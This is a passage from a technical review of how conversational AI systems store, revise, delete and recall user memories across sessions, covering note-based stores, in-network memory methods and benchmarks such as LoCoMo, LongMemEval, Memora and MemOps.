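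How the software presents a note also affects what the model can do with it. Zep presents each fact with the dates between which it was true, so a model that receives both "vegetarian, until May" and "eats fish, since May" can tell which is current. *Beyond Dialogue Time* (2026) criticizes Zep for storing these dates but ignoring time when it searches. If the search returns only the older fact, its end date shows that it is out of date, but the model still doesn't know what replaced it.

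Agent Zero Memory lets the model cite only notes that it opened while preparing its answer. The cited notes must support every claim in the answer, and if the model can't find such support, it has to say that it doesn't know. The software can enforce the condition on citations, but a language model judges whether a note really supports a claim, and it can get this wrong. Isabella, for example, could have cited a genuine memory of her neighbour's candidacy to support the announcement she invented. Zhu and Wu therefore go too far when they conclude that the design rules out fabrication. But the rule does make such errors easier to catch, because the user can open the cited message.

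The rule also suits questions about the past better than requests for help. If someone asks when they last saw the dentist, "I don't know" is a good answer when the store is empty. But when Maya asks for a noodle dish, she expects a recipe whether or not the software finds a note about her. If a note about an allergy is missing, the software can't distinguish that from her having no allergy.

### Revising or deleting it

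People change, so a store that only adds entries will eventually contain contradictions. Multi-Session Chat's summariser only added lines, but this did little harm because the workers were playing fixed characters. In a more realistic example from Ke and colleagues, a user says that coffee is the only thing that helps them focus, and later that it makes their heart race. When the user asks for something to keep them awake, a system that treats both remarks alike may well recommend coffee.

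Mem0 deals with this when it saves a fact. For each new fact, the software finds the ten most similar notes, and a language model picks one of four operations:

- Add the fact as a new note, if the store has nothing equivalent.
- Update an existing note with the new information.
- Delete an existing note that the new fact contradicts.
- Do nothing, if the store already covers it.

For "I eat fish now", the right choice is to update the old note to something like "vegetarian, but eats fish". If the model treats the new fact as a contradiction and deletes the old note, the store no longer shows that the user avoids meat. If it treats the fact as unrelated and adds a separate note, the search has to choose between the two, as before. Zhu and Wu object that updates and deletions also destroy the history, so nobody can later find out what the store used to contain, or undo the change if the model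 misunderstood a joke.

Zep keeps an old fact when a new one contradicts it. A language model compares each new fact with related ones, and if two conflict over the same period, Zep records that the older one stopped being true when the newer one began. *Graph-based Agent Memory* (2026) explains that this takes two timelines, one for when a fact was true in the world and one for when the system recorded it. If Maya writes on 20 March that, according to a test on 10 March, her allergy has gone, the change is dated 10 March on the first timeline and 20 March on the second. Database designers have long made the same distinction.

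| Fact | True from | True until | Recorded | Marked out of date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya has a peanut allergy | Unknown | 10 March | 2 March | 20 March |
| Maya has no peanut allergy | 10 March | – | 20 March | – |

If she asks why the chatbot warned her about satay sauce on 15 March, the software can find the reason in the table. Her allergy had already gone by then, but the chatbot had no record of that for another five days. If each note had only one date, the software couldn't distinguish this from a mistake.

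*A Graph-Native Bitemporal Memory Store for Conversational AI Agents* (2026) achieves something similar by giving each memory a fixed identity and adding a new version whenever its content changes. Other systems wait until somebody asks a question to work out which fact is current. *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (2026) describes one, APEX-MEM, that only adds to its store. This prevents a hasty update from destroying information, but the model has to resolve the conflict again for each question, and it can do so only if the search returns both facts.

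The designs leave different things in the store when the vegetarian user says "I eat fish now".

| Design | What the store contains afterwards | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-Session Chat | Both notes, with equal standing | The search returns the old one |
| *Generative Agents* | Both notes, with the new one scored as more recent | A recent lookup makes the old one count as fresh |
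| MemGPT | Whatever the model writes in its permanent notes, plus both original messages | The model doesn't edit its notes |
| Mem0 | One merged note, only the new note, or both | The language model picks the wrong operation |
| Zep | Both facts, with an end date on the old one if the language model sees a conflict | The language model misses the conflict, or sees one that isn't there |
| Agent Zero Memory | Both as dated events that link to the original messages | The model opens only the older event |

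A memory store that records dates can still give outdated answers. *Fortunate Recall* (2026) tested a system based on Zep's graph with questions designed to expose outdated memories. On 75 questions about preferences that had since changed, the system passed 40% and gave an outdated answer to 27%. The graph stores an appointment in the same way as a part of someone's identity, so the researchers added rules for how different kinds of fact should age. The pass rate rose to 61% and the share of outdated answers fell to 13%. That share also fell from 24% to 7% on questions about arrangements that had expired, such as an appointment last week, and from 43% to 20% on questions about facts with several versions. The people who devised the rules also wrote these hard questions, so the figures are weak evidence of how often an ordinary user would get an outdated answer.

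New information can also make a note false without mentioning its subject. If a user says they have moved to Osaka, the stored notes about their favourite local bakery and Tuesday running club are probably out of date, but neither note resembles a sentence about moving house. A system that compares a new fact only with the most similar notes will probably miss both. According to *Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents*, researchers have built a test called STALE for this kind of implicit conflict, along with a method that searches for every note a change might affect. The paper also describes A-TMA, which scores memory upkeep, retrieval and answering separately. This is useful because a single score for the final answer doesn't show a developer which part to fix.

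Zep resolves conflicts by always preferring the newer information. That works when a user's diet changes, but not when the user misspeaks. A user who has told the chatbot many times about a nut allergy might write "I'm fine with nuts" on behalf of a guest, and that message would override all the earlier ones. When a mistake could put someone in hospital, it would be safer to ask the user before changing the note. Zhu and Wu list deciding when to ask the user and when to choose between conflicting facts as future work.

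Keeping history is a drawback only when the user wants something deleted. If Maya asks the chatbot to forget her allergy altogether, marking the fact as out of date isn't enough, because the fact and the message it came from are still stored. Mem0 can delete a note, but its extractor also reads a running summary of the whole conversation, and if the summary mentions the allergy, the extractor could write the note again. To honour Maya's request, the software has to trace the fact from the note back to the original message and forward to every summary that drew on it. The links that Zep and Agent Zero Memory keep between notes and their sources make this easier, although their purpose is to ensure that nothing is lost. In *Fortunate Recall*'s 40 tests of selective forgetting, the system passed 30% without the added rules and 40% with them, which was one of its two lowest pass rates in both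 versions.

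## Can the network itself carry memories between conversations?

Copying notes into the context window doesn't change the network. Researchers have also tried to store memories in the network itself, so that Maya's allergy would affect a new chat even if nothing in the context window mentions it. The fact must then be stored in the network's internal state or its weights.

### A summary of fixed size

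The oldest internal memory is the hidden state of a recurrent network, the list of numbers that the chatbots of 2015 updated after each word:

hₙ = f(hₙ₋₁, wₙ)

Here wₙ is the latest word, and hₙ is all the network keeps of the text so far. Each new word can alter what hₙ retains of earlier words. Serban, Sordoni and colleagues (2015), in *Building End-To-End Dialogue Systems Using Generative Hierarchical Neural Network Models*, reduced the number of updates by adding a second network that updates once per message. An encoder turns each message into a vector, this context network uses the vector to update its state, and a decoder writes the reply from that state. After ten messages of 20 words, information from the end of the first message has gone through nine later updates instead of 180.

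Serban and colleagues tested a hierarchical model on 196,308 three-message exchanges from film scripts, and it did no better in perplexity than an ordinary recurrent network. Perplexity, where lower is better, was 36.6 for the hierarchical model and 35.6 for the ordinary one, and 27.1 for both after pretraining on film subtitles. The exchanges averaged only 53 tokens, so long-range memory was of little use. The researchers had also replaced every name and number with a placeholder, so the model couldn't have learned to remember a user's name or age.

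The context state had 300 numbers (1,200 in the pretrained version), however long the conversation was. At 32 bits each, 300 numbers hold 9,600 bits. A perplexity of 36.6 corresponds to about 5.2 bits per token, so even a perfect code could store at most about 1,850 tokens of such dialogue. A trained network will probably store far fewer. Training also favours information that helps predict the next words, so the state is more likely to keep the general topic than a detail such as a peanut allergy.

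Old details can also fade. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *DPPM*, consider two histories that differ only at step i. If each later update shrinks the difference between the resulting states to at most κ times its previous size, then after T steps at most κ^(T−i) of the original difference remains. With κ = 0.9, a detail from 32 steps ago keeps at most about 3% of its effect.

Profile memory networks avoid this problem by storing each line of a profile separately, though the network still receives the lines as text. In *Personalization in Goal-oriented Dialog*, Joshi, Mi and Faltings (2017) gave a restaurant-booking bot separate memories for the user's profile and the conversation. Its accuracy at suggesting restaurants rose from 59% to 69%, but its accuracy at gathering the details of a request fell from nearly 100% to 86%.

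### Training on the user's conversations

A company could instead train the model further on Maya's messages. Because all users share the weights, it would normally give her an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the software loads with each of her requests. The common kind, LoRA, replaces a weight matrix W with

W + s · BA

where B and A are narrow matrices that training adjusts and s is a scale. If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the adapter's rank (the width of B) is 64, then B and A together have 524,288 numbers, about 3% as many as W.

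Li (2026), in *User as Engram*, trained such adapters on a small research model for 20 invented users, with 1,500 training steps per fact. With the adapters, the model recalled 99% of the facts when asked directly. But its loss on unrelated text more than tripled, and it answered only 6% of questions that required applying a fact, fewer than before the training. On four stronger models that had already learned to follow instructions, the adapters improved answers to such questions on average and made them worse for at most 20% of users. Li argues that the stronger models' reasoning hides the damage.

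This damage is a form of catastrophic forgetting, in which new training overwrites what the network already knew. A simple memory shows how it happens. Suppose a matrix stores facts under keys, which are vectors of length 1, and an update changes the answer under key k by d. Chen and colleagues give the effect on the answer under any other key k′ as

(k · k′) d

If the keys are at right angles, k · k′ is 0 and the other answer stays the same. If k · k′ is 0.6, the other answer shifts by 60% of the change. A peanut allergy and a shellfish allergy would probably have similar keys, so updating one could alter the answer about the other. Developers can protect the weights that matter most to old knowledge or mix old examples into the new training, but Li notes that the problem persists in large language models.

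The same overlap makes a single fact hard to correct or delete. An adapter has no entry for "peanut allergy" that a program could remove. Training it on "Maya has no peanut allergy" makes that sentence more likely, but doesn't guarantee that the model will stop warning her about satay sauce. The surest fix is to discard the adapter and train a new one without the fact. At the rate in Li's test, removing one fact out of 100 would take 148,500 training steps, because the new adapter has to learn the other 99. The company would also need to keep those 99 facts as text, so it would have a store outside the network anyway.

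Li's own method stores facts in a large table beside the model's usual layers. A fixed calculation converts the last few tokens into row numbers, so the same words always lead to the same rows. Storing a fact changes only about 16 rows, and removing the user's rows restores the original model exactly. A hundred facts take up 88 kilobytes, compared with 14.2 megabytes for an adapter.

But the table matches facts by their wording rather than their meaning. Li stored pairs of facts such as "my doctor is Patel" and "Patel works at Globex", then asked questions like "where does my doctor work?" The model answered correctly 91% of the time when the question ended in the same words as the second fact, and 13% of the time when it had to connect the two facts. If Maya's allergy is stored under "I am allergic to", a request for noodles won't retrieve it.

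### Networks that learn while they read

Google researchers have put a small network inside the model whose weights change as it reads. In *Titans* (Behrouz, Zhong and Mirrokni, 2025), attention handles recent text and this memory network, M, handles older text. The model turns each token x into a key k and a value v, and measures how badly M predicts the value from the key:

ℓ = ‖M(k) − v‖²

It then updates the memory:

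Sₜ = ηₜSₜ₋₁ − θₜ∇ℓ(Mₜ₋₁; xₜ)

Mₜ = (1 − αₜ)Mₜ₋₁ + Sₜ

The gradient ∇ℓ measures how M's weights would have to change to reduce the error. Behrouz and colleagues call it surprise, because it is large when the value is far from what M predicted. For each token, the model sets the weight θ given to the new surprise, the share η of the previous surprise that carries over, and the share α of the memory that it erases.

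Suppose M is a single weight, currently 1, with a key of 1, θ = 0.1 and the other settings at zero. A value of 1.2 gives a gradient of 2 × (1 − 1.2) = −0.4, so the weight rises by 0.04. A value of 5 gives a gradient of −8, so the weight rises by 0.8, twenty times as much. Carrying over some surprise keeps the memory changing for a while after a surprising token, so that it also stores what follows.

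Surprise can be a poor guide to importance, since a random booking code is harder to predict than an ordinary sentence like "I'm allergic to peanuts." Erasure also adds up quickly. If α stayed at 0.01, 37% of a stored item would remain after 100 tokens and almost nothing after 1,000, so the model has to learn when to keep α near zero.

The Titans models are small, with 170 to 760 million weights, but they did well against networks of similar size. At the largest size, the best version reached a perplexity of 18.6 on a standard text collection, compared with 25.2 for a transformer and 19.9 for the best rival that combined attention with a recurrent memory. In the hardest version of a test that hides one item in 16,000 tokens of text, the best Titans model found it 95% of the time, while three rival recurrent networks never did. Forgetting also helped, since the memory module's accuracy on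 long texts fell from 92.7% to 85.6% without the erasure term.

None of these tests used dialogue. *Titans Revisited* (2025) reports that the original paper was hard to reproduce because it came without code and left several design choices unclear.

Titans also doesn't carry anything from one conversation to the next by itself. In *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025), some of the same researchers acknowledge that what such a memory learns is lost once the context is gone. They compare today's language models to people with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories but can't form lasting new ones. Titans would still have Maya's allergy stored on Thursday only if the software saved a separate copy of M for her.

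Their newer design, Hope, uses a chain of memory blocks that update at different speeds. A block with interval C adds up its corrections over C tokens and applies them together, so one block might change every 10 tokens and another every 1,000. If a fast block loses something, a slower one may still hold it and help restore it. Behrouz and colleagues report promising results on learning new languages, answering questions about new text and handling long inputs, but none of the experiments they list tests whether Hope remembers a user.

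### Tests on facts about users

Few researchers have tested memory inside the network on dialogue or user facts. Most of those tests date from 2026 and use small models, and their designs vary:

- *Latent Personal Memory* (2026) learns a small matrix for each user, which a shared network turns into extra input for an unchanged language model.
- *Locas* (2026) writes a dialogue into added weights as the model reads it.
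- *δ-mem* (2026) keeps a state of only 8 by 8 numbers and recovers some useful history after the text is gone.
- *Metis* (2026) builds a lasting, changeable memory state into the model.
- *RPMem* (2026) updates a memory after each session and turns it into an adapter.

According to a newsletter's account of *Metis*, the largest version scored 26.7 on LoCoMo, a test of questions about long conversations, after the conversations had been removed. The ordinary model scored about 0.1. This shows that the state retains some information, but any working memory would beat a model with no information about the conversations.

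Chen and colleagues ran a broader comparison. Their system, DPPM, splits the user's history into segments and turns each one into a vector. One path takes a weighted average of all the vectors, so information from early segments doesn't have to pass through a long series of updates. The average would be the same if the segments were reordered, so it can't distinguish a vegetarian who started eating fish from a fish-eater who became vegetarian. A second path therefore reads the segments in sequence and records changes. A decoder turns the combined result into an adapter, and the model answers without seeing the history.

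The table gives accuracy on two tests of whether replies suit the user. In PrefEval, up to 300 turns separate the user's preference from the question. All the methods use a model with 4 billion weights except Metis, which uses one with 27 billion.

| Method | PersonaMem-v2 | PrefEval |
|---|---|---|
| No history | 28.5% | 37.7% |
| Whole history as text | 33.0% | 45.3% |
| Mem0's notes | 30.5% | 75.5% |
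| δ-mem | 30.6% | 37.2% |
| Metis | 34.7% | 43.2% |
| RPMem | 45.7% | 82.5% |
| DPPM | 54.2% | 86.8% |
| Correct user facts supplied | 61.1% | 93.5% |

DPPM scores well above Mem0, but the comparison favours it. Chen and colleagues trained DPPM and RPMem on examples from each test, with different users or topics held back for scoring, but used Metis and δ-mem as released. *RPMem* reports that such training, applied to the part of a smaller Metis model that writes memories, raised the model's accuracy on another preference test from 80.5% to 87.0%. The table therefore shows that a small model can learn to use a memory in its weights for a particular kind of question, but not that it would beat notes in ordinary use.

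DPPM also kept old information better than RPMem. Chen and colleagues changed one preference and measured how much the final memory changed. After 32 unrelated segments, DPPM's memory kept 97% of its original sensitivity to that change when trained for one test and 67% when trained for another, compared with 27% and 12% for RPMem. On questions that check whether a system mistakes someone else's information, such as a sister's diet, for the user's, DPPM scored 50.2% and RPMem 13.7%, so DPPM still failed about half the time.

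It also scored nearly 22 points higher than RPMem on requests to stop using a piece of information. But those questions test whether the reply leaves the information out, not whether the memory still contains it.

### Inside the network or outside it

| | Notes outside | Trained adapter | Li's table rows | State built while reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capacity | Grows with each note, but searching gets harder | Same size for any number of facts | 35% recall with 1,000 facts | Fixed, and old items may fade |
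| Cost of saving | Low | 1,500 training steps per fact in Li's test | About a second per fact, more when many interact | One reading of the conversation |
| Cost per reply | A search, plus tokens for the notes | Loading the adapter | Swapping in the rows | Loading the state |
| Correction | Edit the note | Train again | Rewrite the rows | Tell the model, if it has learned to revise |
| Deletion | Delete the note and its copies | Train again without the fact | Remove the rows | Rebuild without the fact |
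| Inspection by the user | Readable | Not readable | Not readable, unless the company keeps a list | Not readable |

The best argument for storing memories in the network is that it doesn't depend on a search. A search for "noodles" can miss Maya's allergy, but an adapter affects every reply. It's also fast. DPPM computed answers about three times as fast as a system that retrieved text and 63 times as fast as one that read the whole history, not counting the time DPPM needed to process the history beforehand.

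Li also argues that retrieval does worse than his table as the number of facts grows. His table answered 44% of indirect questions when paired with a shared adapter that had learned from other users how to reason with personal facts, and ordinary retrieval fell below that once there were 100 facts to search. However, the table held only the user's own 34 facts, while the search covered up to 1,000, most of them from other users. A service that kept each user's notes separate wouldn't have this problem until one person had that many facts. When Li stored 1,000 facts in a single user's table, recall fell to 35%.

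Maya can read notes kept outside the network, and the notes still work when the company changes its model. Chen and colleagues trained a separate memory module for each model they tested, and Li's method needs a model pretrained with the table. A company that replaced such a model would have to rebuild every user's memory from saved conversations.

The two approaches also work together. When Li combined retrieval with the shared adapter, the model answered 54% of indirect questions with 34 facts to search and 47% with 1,000, beating the table at every size. The users were invented and the model was small, but the result favours training the weights in the general skill of using personal facts and storing the facts themselves as text, so that a fact can be deleted without retraining.

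## How well do systems recall facts across sessions when tested?

Notes kept outside the network help only if the system retrieves the right one when the user needs it. Researchers test this by giving a system many past conversations and asking questions about them in a new session. On the two most widely used tests, the best systems now answer around 95% of questions correctly. On newer tests, in which users change their plans or ask the chatbot to forget something, scores over long histories range from almost zero to about 85%.

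### The two standard tests

Maharana, Lee and colleagues (2024) introduced LoCoMo, a set of long conversations, each between two invented people, in *Evaluating Very Long-Term Conversational Memory of LLM Agents*. The researchers gave each of two language-model agents a persona and a timeline of life events, and had them chat over many sessions. Human annotators then edited the conversations to remove inconsistencies. The ten public conversations average 27 sessions and about 16,600 tokens, according to *AMA* (2026). *LycheeMemory V2* (2026) counts 1,986 questions about them.

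*LongMemEval* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2024) uses conversations between a user and an assistant, which is closer to how people use chatbots. It has 500 questions, each with its own chat history. A language model played the user and mentioned the needed fact in passing while asking for help. For example, the user might mention buying a car while asking about car insurance. The researchers edited about 70% of these sessions by hand and then mixed them with unrelated ones. Each history has about 50 sessions and 115,000 tokens in the smaller version, and 500 sessions and 1.5 million tokens in the larger.

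The table has an example of each main kind of question. The book question comes from *AgentMemBench* (Cherif, 2026), and the questions about exercise, March and the lens come from Sen and colleagues. The last two examples in the table are invented.

| Kind of question | Example | What a right answer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Single fact | Which book did I say I wanted to read, back in our first session? | One old message |
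| Several sessions combined | How many times did I exercise? | Every mention, counted once |
| Time | What did I do last March? | The dates of events, not just of messages |
| Updated fact | What camera lens did I buy most recently? | The latest purchase and not an earlier one |
| Preference | Can you suggest a noodle dish? (from Maya) | A dish without peanuts, though the question doesn't mention them |
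| Question to decline | Which hospital treated my allergic reaction? (from Maya, who never mentioned one) | A reply that she hasn't said |

LoCoMo has no category for updated facts or preferences. Both speakers in its conversations are supposed to be people, so it also can't test whether an assistant remembers what it told the user, as some LongMemEval questions do.

In LongMemEval's original tests, GPT-4o answered 87.0% of the questions correctly when given only the sessions that contained the answer, and 60.6% when given the whole 115,000-token history. The researchers also typed short histories of three to six sessions into ChatGPT, which stored notes about its users. Running on GPT-4o, ChatGPT answered 58% of 97 questions correctly, compared with 92% for GPT-4o when given the same conversations as text. ChatGPT tended to overwrite important notes as the chat went on.

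Scores have since risen sharply. Sen and colleagues report 95.6% for their own system, Chronos, on the smaller version of LongMemEval. Zhu and Wu report the same figure for theirs, Agent Zero Memory, and 93.6% on LoCoMo.

### Whole history, retrieved messages or organised notes

A developer can give the model the entire history, search the old messages for relevant ones, or have software turn the messages into notes beforehand. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared all three approaches in *Back to Basics*, using GPT-4o-mini to write every answer. Higher scores in their results table are better.

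| Approach | LoCoMo | LongMemEval, smaller | LongMemEval, larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history | 12.2 | 11.5 | 5.7 |
| Plain retrieval by embedding | 15.8 | 13.4 | 11.9 |
| Running summaries (RecurSum) | 9.1 | 12.3 | 10.0 |
| Linked notes (A-Mem) | 14.7 | 13.7 | – |
| Text stored at several levels of detail (MemGAS) | 17.7 | 20.7 | 16.9 |
| Nano-Memory, their own system | 22.7 | 21.1 | 18.1 |

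The scores look very low partly because they are F1 scores, which measure word overlap between a system's answer and the reference answer. If the reference is "Dune" and the system replies "You said you wanted to read Dune", recall is complete but only one of the reply's seven words matches, so a correct reply scores 25 out of 100. The scores can help rank the systems, but they don't show how often each was right.

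Plain retrieval beat giving the model the whole history on all three sets, with about a tenth of the text or less. On LoCoMo, the model read about 2,300 tokens instead of 20,000. On the larger LongMemEval, the whole history didn't fit, so the model saw at most 128,000 of its 1.5 million tokens. Among methods that organise the text in advance, running summaries did worse than plain retrieval every time, linked notes did about as well, and MemGAS did clearly better.

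Wu, Chen and colleagues conclude that retrieval and generation are enough, if the retrieval is good. Their system, Nano-Memory, stores the raw conversations and writes no notes. When a question arrives, the software compares it with every past exchange (a user's message and the reply to it) and gives each session the score of its best match:

score(session) = maxⱼ sim(question, exchange j)

Suppose one exchange in a 20-exchange session has a similarity of 0.9 to the question and the others have 0.1, while every exchange in another session has 0.3. Averaging gives the first session 0.14 and the second 0.30, so the software would wrongly choose the second. Taking the maximum gives 0.9 and 0.3, which correctly puts the first session ahead. With the maximum, the software ranked the right session in its top three results 69% of the time on LoCoMo, compared with 50% for plain retrieval.

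Another language model then cuts the three best sessions down to the passages that bear on the question. On LoCoMo, the new scoring rule raised F1 from 15.8 to 19.6, and the filter raised it to 22.7. The filter is arguably a kind of note-taking done after the question arrives, which gives it an advantage over software that extracts notes in advance, because it can use the question to choose what to keep. But it adds a step before every answer, a drawback that Wu, Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

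Nano-Memory's advantage also depends on how the answers are scored. On another set of conversations, LongMTBench+, it scored 42.4 on word overlap, against 36.1 for using the whole history. But with GPT-4o as the judge, the whole history scored higher, at 67.4 against 64.2. Both systems may have known the facts and phrased their answers differently.

Sen and colleagues argue that searching past messages isn't enough to answer questions about time. A search for "exercise" finds messages about exercise, but the model still has to work out when each workout took place and which messages describe the same one. Chronos therefore keeps the raw messages and adds an index of dated events. Sen and colleagues credit this index with a 58.9% gain over a baseline, compared with 15.5 to 22.3% for each of the other components.

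LongMemEval's experiments support adding extracted user facts to stored messages, but not replacing the messages with them. On the larger version of the benchmark, Wu, Wang and colleagues attached the facts to each stored exchange as extra text for the search to match. This raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 67.0% to 72.0% when it read the ten best exchanges. Storing only the facts lowered accuracy overall because details were lost. The exception was questions that combine several sessions, probably because short facts in a uniform format are easier to find and count.

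The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. Nano-Memory, Chronos and Agent Zero Memory all keep the original messages and differ in what they add. There is fairly strong evidence that notes shouldn't replace messages, but much weaker evidence on whether an elaborate structure beats a good search. *Back to Basics* didn't test Chronos, Zep or Mem0, and on the smaller LongMemEval, MemGAS came within 0.4 points of Nano-Memory.

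In AgentMemBench, Cherif compared five memory strategies: keeping only recent messages, searching by embedding, building a graph, writing summaries, and keeping recent messages plus web results. On 200 LoCoMo questions, embedding search put the right session in its top five results 57.3% of the time, while none of the other strategies exceeded 0.5%. Cherif concludes that only embedding search works over long spans.

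That goes too far. A strategy that keeps only the last 16 messages was bound to fail on questions about much older sessions. Simple off-the-shelf language software built the graph, not a large language model, so its failure shows little about systems like Zep. Cherif also didn't test keyword search, which did well in MemOps, described below. Finding the right session didn't produce good answers either. The shared-word score was 11.2 with embedding search and about 4.5 with the others. One small model, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote all the answers, and a stronger model might have made better use of the same passages. Qwen2.5-7B also judged whether the answers were faithful to the retrieved text.

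### Facts that change

*From Recall to Forgetting* (Uddin, Shubham and colleagues, 2026) reports that two sessions or fewer are enough to answer 94% of the questions in LoCoMo and 85% of those in LongMemEval, two standard tests. The paper's own test, Memora, simulates ten users for a week, a month or a quarter. Software keeps an exact record of everything each user adds, changes or withdraws, and language models turn the record into conversations. In the quarterly version, each user has about 2,000 sessions, and a question draws on 28 of them on average.

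An ordinary score rewards a reply for including the right facts and ignores any outdated ones beside them. Memora's score subtracts a penalty:

score = max(0, P − λ(1 − A))

P is the share of current facts that the reply includes, A is the share of outdated facts that it leaves out, and λ is the share of all checked facts that are outdated. Suppose Maya has moved her dinner from Saturday to Sunday, and the reply should include Sunday, eight guests and no peanuts, but not Saturday. If the reply plans a peanut-free dinner for eight on Saturday, then P = 2/3, A = 0 and λ = 1/4. It scores about 0.42, compared with 0.67 under ordinary scoring.

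The next table gives the scores out of 100 for one week of history and for a quarter. The first three rows are models that read the conversations directly, without hidden reasoning, and the rest are memory systems.

| System | Remembering | Recommending | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 25.3 → 23.4 | 54.8 → 53.4 | 4.7 → 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27.5 → 21.3 | 43.6 → 44.0 | 6.7 → 5.5 |
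| Gemini 3 Pro | 20.4 → 17.3 | 45.1 → 52.6 | 6.7 → 4.0 |
| A-Mem | 71.8 → 40.8 | 35.0 → 35.0 | 2.0 → 5.0 |
| LangMem | 71.2 → 39.1 | 48.9 → 33.9 | 30.0 → 11.0 |
| Mem0 | 40.4 → 19.9 | 52.6 → 38.5 | 16.0 → 2.0 |

The memory systems' advantage in remembering shrank as the history grew. Almost every system failed on reasoning questions, such as how much of a monthly budget is left after many separate purchases. Uddin and colleagues examined 25 wrong answers to such questions from the best memory system and found that it had retrieved only some of the relevant facts each time. In 16 of 25 failed recommendations, the system relied on an outdated preference. For example, it suggested a historical biography to a user who had moved from non-fiction to contemporary fiction.

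As the history grew from a week to a quarter, the memory systems' penalty for outdated facts also rose, from 18.2 to 29.5 points (out of 300, for the three tasks together), because their stores filled up with facts that were no longer true. For models reading the history directly, the penalty fell from 32.6 to 17.8. Uddin and colleagues attribute the fall to histories that outgrew the context window, so that relevant information never reached the model.

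This makes the comparison between the two groups hard to interpret. The large models were given only as much history as fitted, so their low scores partly reflect how much was cut off. The memory systems searched the full history but used the much weaker GPT-4o-mini to write their answers. The experiment did not test GPT-5.2 with a memory system, which would be closer to a current chatbot. The simulated users also have about 22 sessions a day, which is unusually many.

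MemOps, by Hao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), scores remembering, updating and forgetting as separate operations. In one kind of test, a user mentions a temporary password and some other fact, then asks the chatbot to forget only the password. Using the password later counts as a leak, and losing the other fact counts as forgetting too much. The models answered each of 2,006 questions in two settings. In the easy one, the relevant conversation (about 2,600 tokens) came directly before the question. In the hard one, it was scattered through about 61,000 tokens of other chat, including passages that resembled the relevant fact but didn't change it.

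The table covers the hard setting. The last column gives the rate at which systems reused something the user had asked them to forget.

| System | All questions | Remember | Update | Forget | Leaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, whole history | 79.0% | 81.1% | 83.8% | 73.5% | 26.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, whole history | 79.0% | 82.6% | 84.7% | 76.8% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash, whole history | 79.8% | 84.3% | 81.8% | 82.0% | 16.3% |
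| Gemini 3 Flash, whole history | 66.3% | 70.3% | 73.4% | 66.8% | 11.6% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, whole history | 79.8% | 83.8% | 82.5% | 78.5% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, retrieved sessions | 84.5% | 89.7% | 82.1% | 80.7% | 24.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini, retrieved single messages | 61.8% | 75.7% | 51.9% | 65.0% | 19.5% |
| MemOS | 78.5% | 86.0% | 80.2% | 77.0% | 22.0% |
| Mem0 | 54.3% | 64.5% | 51.0% | 58.0% | 13.5% |

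The three GPT-4.1-mini rows are the most useful because only the method changes. Keyword search that returned whole sessions beat reading everything by almost five points. The same search returning single messages did 23 points worse. The biggest drop, from 78.5% to 44.4%, was on questions that require recovering a series of changes in order, and the next biggest was on updates. A correction such as "make it Sunday instead" means little without the messages around it. Hao and colleagues found the same problem in Mem0, which often located the right session but had kept only short facts from it. MemOS stores longer passages, closer to the original wording. Nano-Memory's approach fits these results, since it finds a session by its best-matching exchange but passes on the whole session for filtering.

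After a correction, models that read the whole history fell back on the old value in only 2 to 4% of cases, but they reused information they had been told to forget in 12 to 27%. Mem0 had a low rate of such reuse, but it also recalled only 64.5% of simple facts, so the low rate may reflect a failure to store information rather than an ability to forget it on request.

Recent models still do worse when the relevant fact is further from the question. Between the easy and the hard setting, Claude Sonnet 4.5 fell from 91.6% to 79.0% and Gemini 3 Flash from 84.8% to 66.3%. Scores dropped more on questions about a whole series of changes, where GPT-4.1-mini fell from 89.0% to 72.7%. Memora and MemOps predate the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

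### Problems with the tests

Many papers leave out the 446 of LoCoMo's 1,986 questions that a system should decline to answer. *RL-Guided Temporal Localization for Dual-Channel Retrieval in Long-Horizon Agent Memory* (October 2026) still drops them. *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved* (2026) explains that most of the systems it compares don't support such questions, and that the questions test something other than reconstructing memories. Omitting them is reasonable when comparing search methods, but it makes the systems look better than they are. A system that answers 90% of the other 1,540 questions correctly and invents an answer to every unanswerable one would score 70% on the full set. Maharana and colleagues' project page reports that models with long context windows did invent answers to these questions.

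LoCoMo's answers also contain mistakes. Sen and colleagues cite a 2025 critique by Daniel Chalef and Preston Rasmussen, which found various technical errors in the test and noted that most sessions fit in a modern context window. Chalef and Rasmussen had a commercial reason to criticise LoCoMo, because they helped to build Zep, which competes with products that advertise LoCoMo scores. Still, even a few errors would matter at the current level of scores. Zhu and Wu claim a lead of 1.1 points on LoCoMo, or about 17 questions if they used the usual 1,540. If, for illustration, 3% of the reference answers were wrong, the errors would affect about 46 questions.

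LongMemEval has a similar problem at the top of its scale. Zhu and Wu's system leads the next-best one by 0.73 points, or about four questions out of 500. That is less than the standard error of a 95.6% score on 500 questions, which is about 0.9 points. When they ran their system with eight language models, accuracy varied by only 3.4 points, while the cost per question varied about thirtyfold. They take this as a sign that accuracy depends mostly on the memory. It could equally mean that the test has become too easy to separate good models from better ones.

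The length of the histories explains part of this. A LoCoMo conversation takes up about 2% of a million-token window, and a history from the smaller LongMemEval about 12%. A system can pass both without external memory if its model handles long inputs well enough. But fitting in the window doesn't guarantee good recall, as the MemOps results at 61,000 tokens show. The larger LongMemEval doesn't fit, but testing on it is so expensive that Wu, Chen and colleagues skipped three of their comparison systems. *Beyond a Million Tokens* introduces BEAM, a set of 100 conversations with up to 10 million tokens each, and criticises earlier tests for lacking a coherent story and mostly testing simple recall.

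These conversations are all at least partly synthetic, which may make the standard tests easier than real use. Wu, Wang and colleagues filled LongMemEval's histories with public chat logs and simulated sessions on other subjects, chosen not to conflict with the needed facts. Unrelated text harms recall much less than similar text does. In a real year of Maya's chats, a system would have to tell a note about Sunday's dinner from notes about dozens of other dinners, some of them cancelled or moved. Memora's simulated users state their changes clearly, so Uddin and colleagues regard its difficulty as a lower bound on that of real use.

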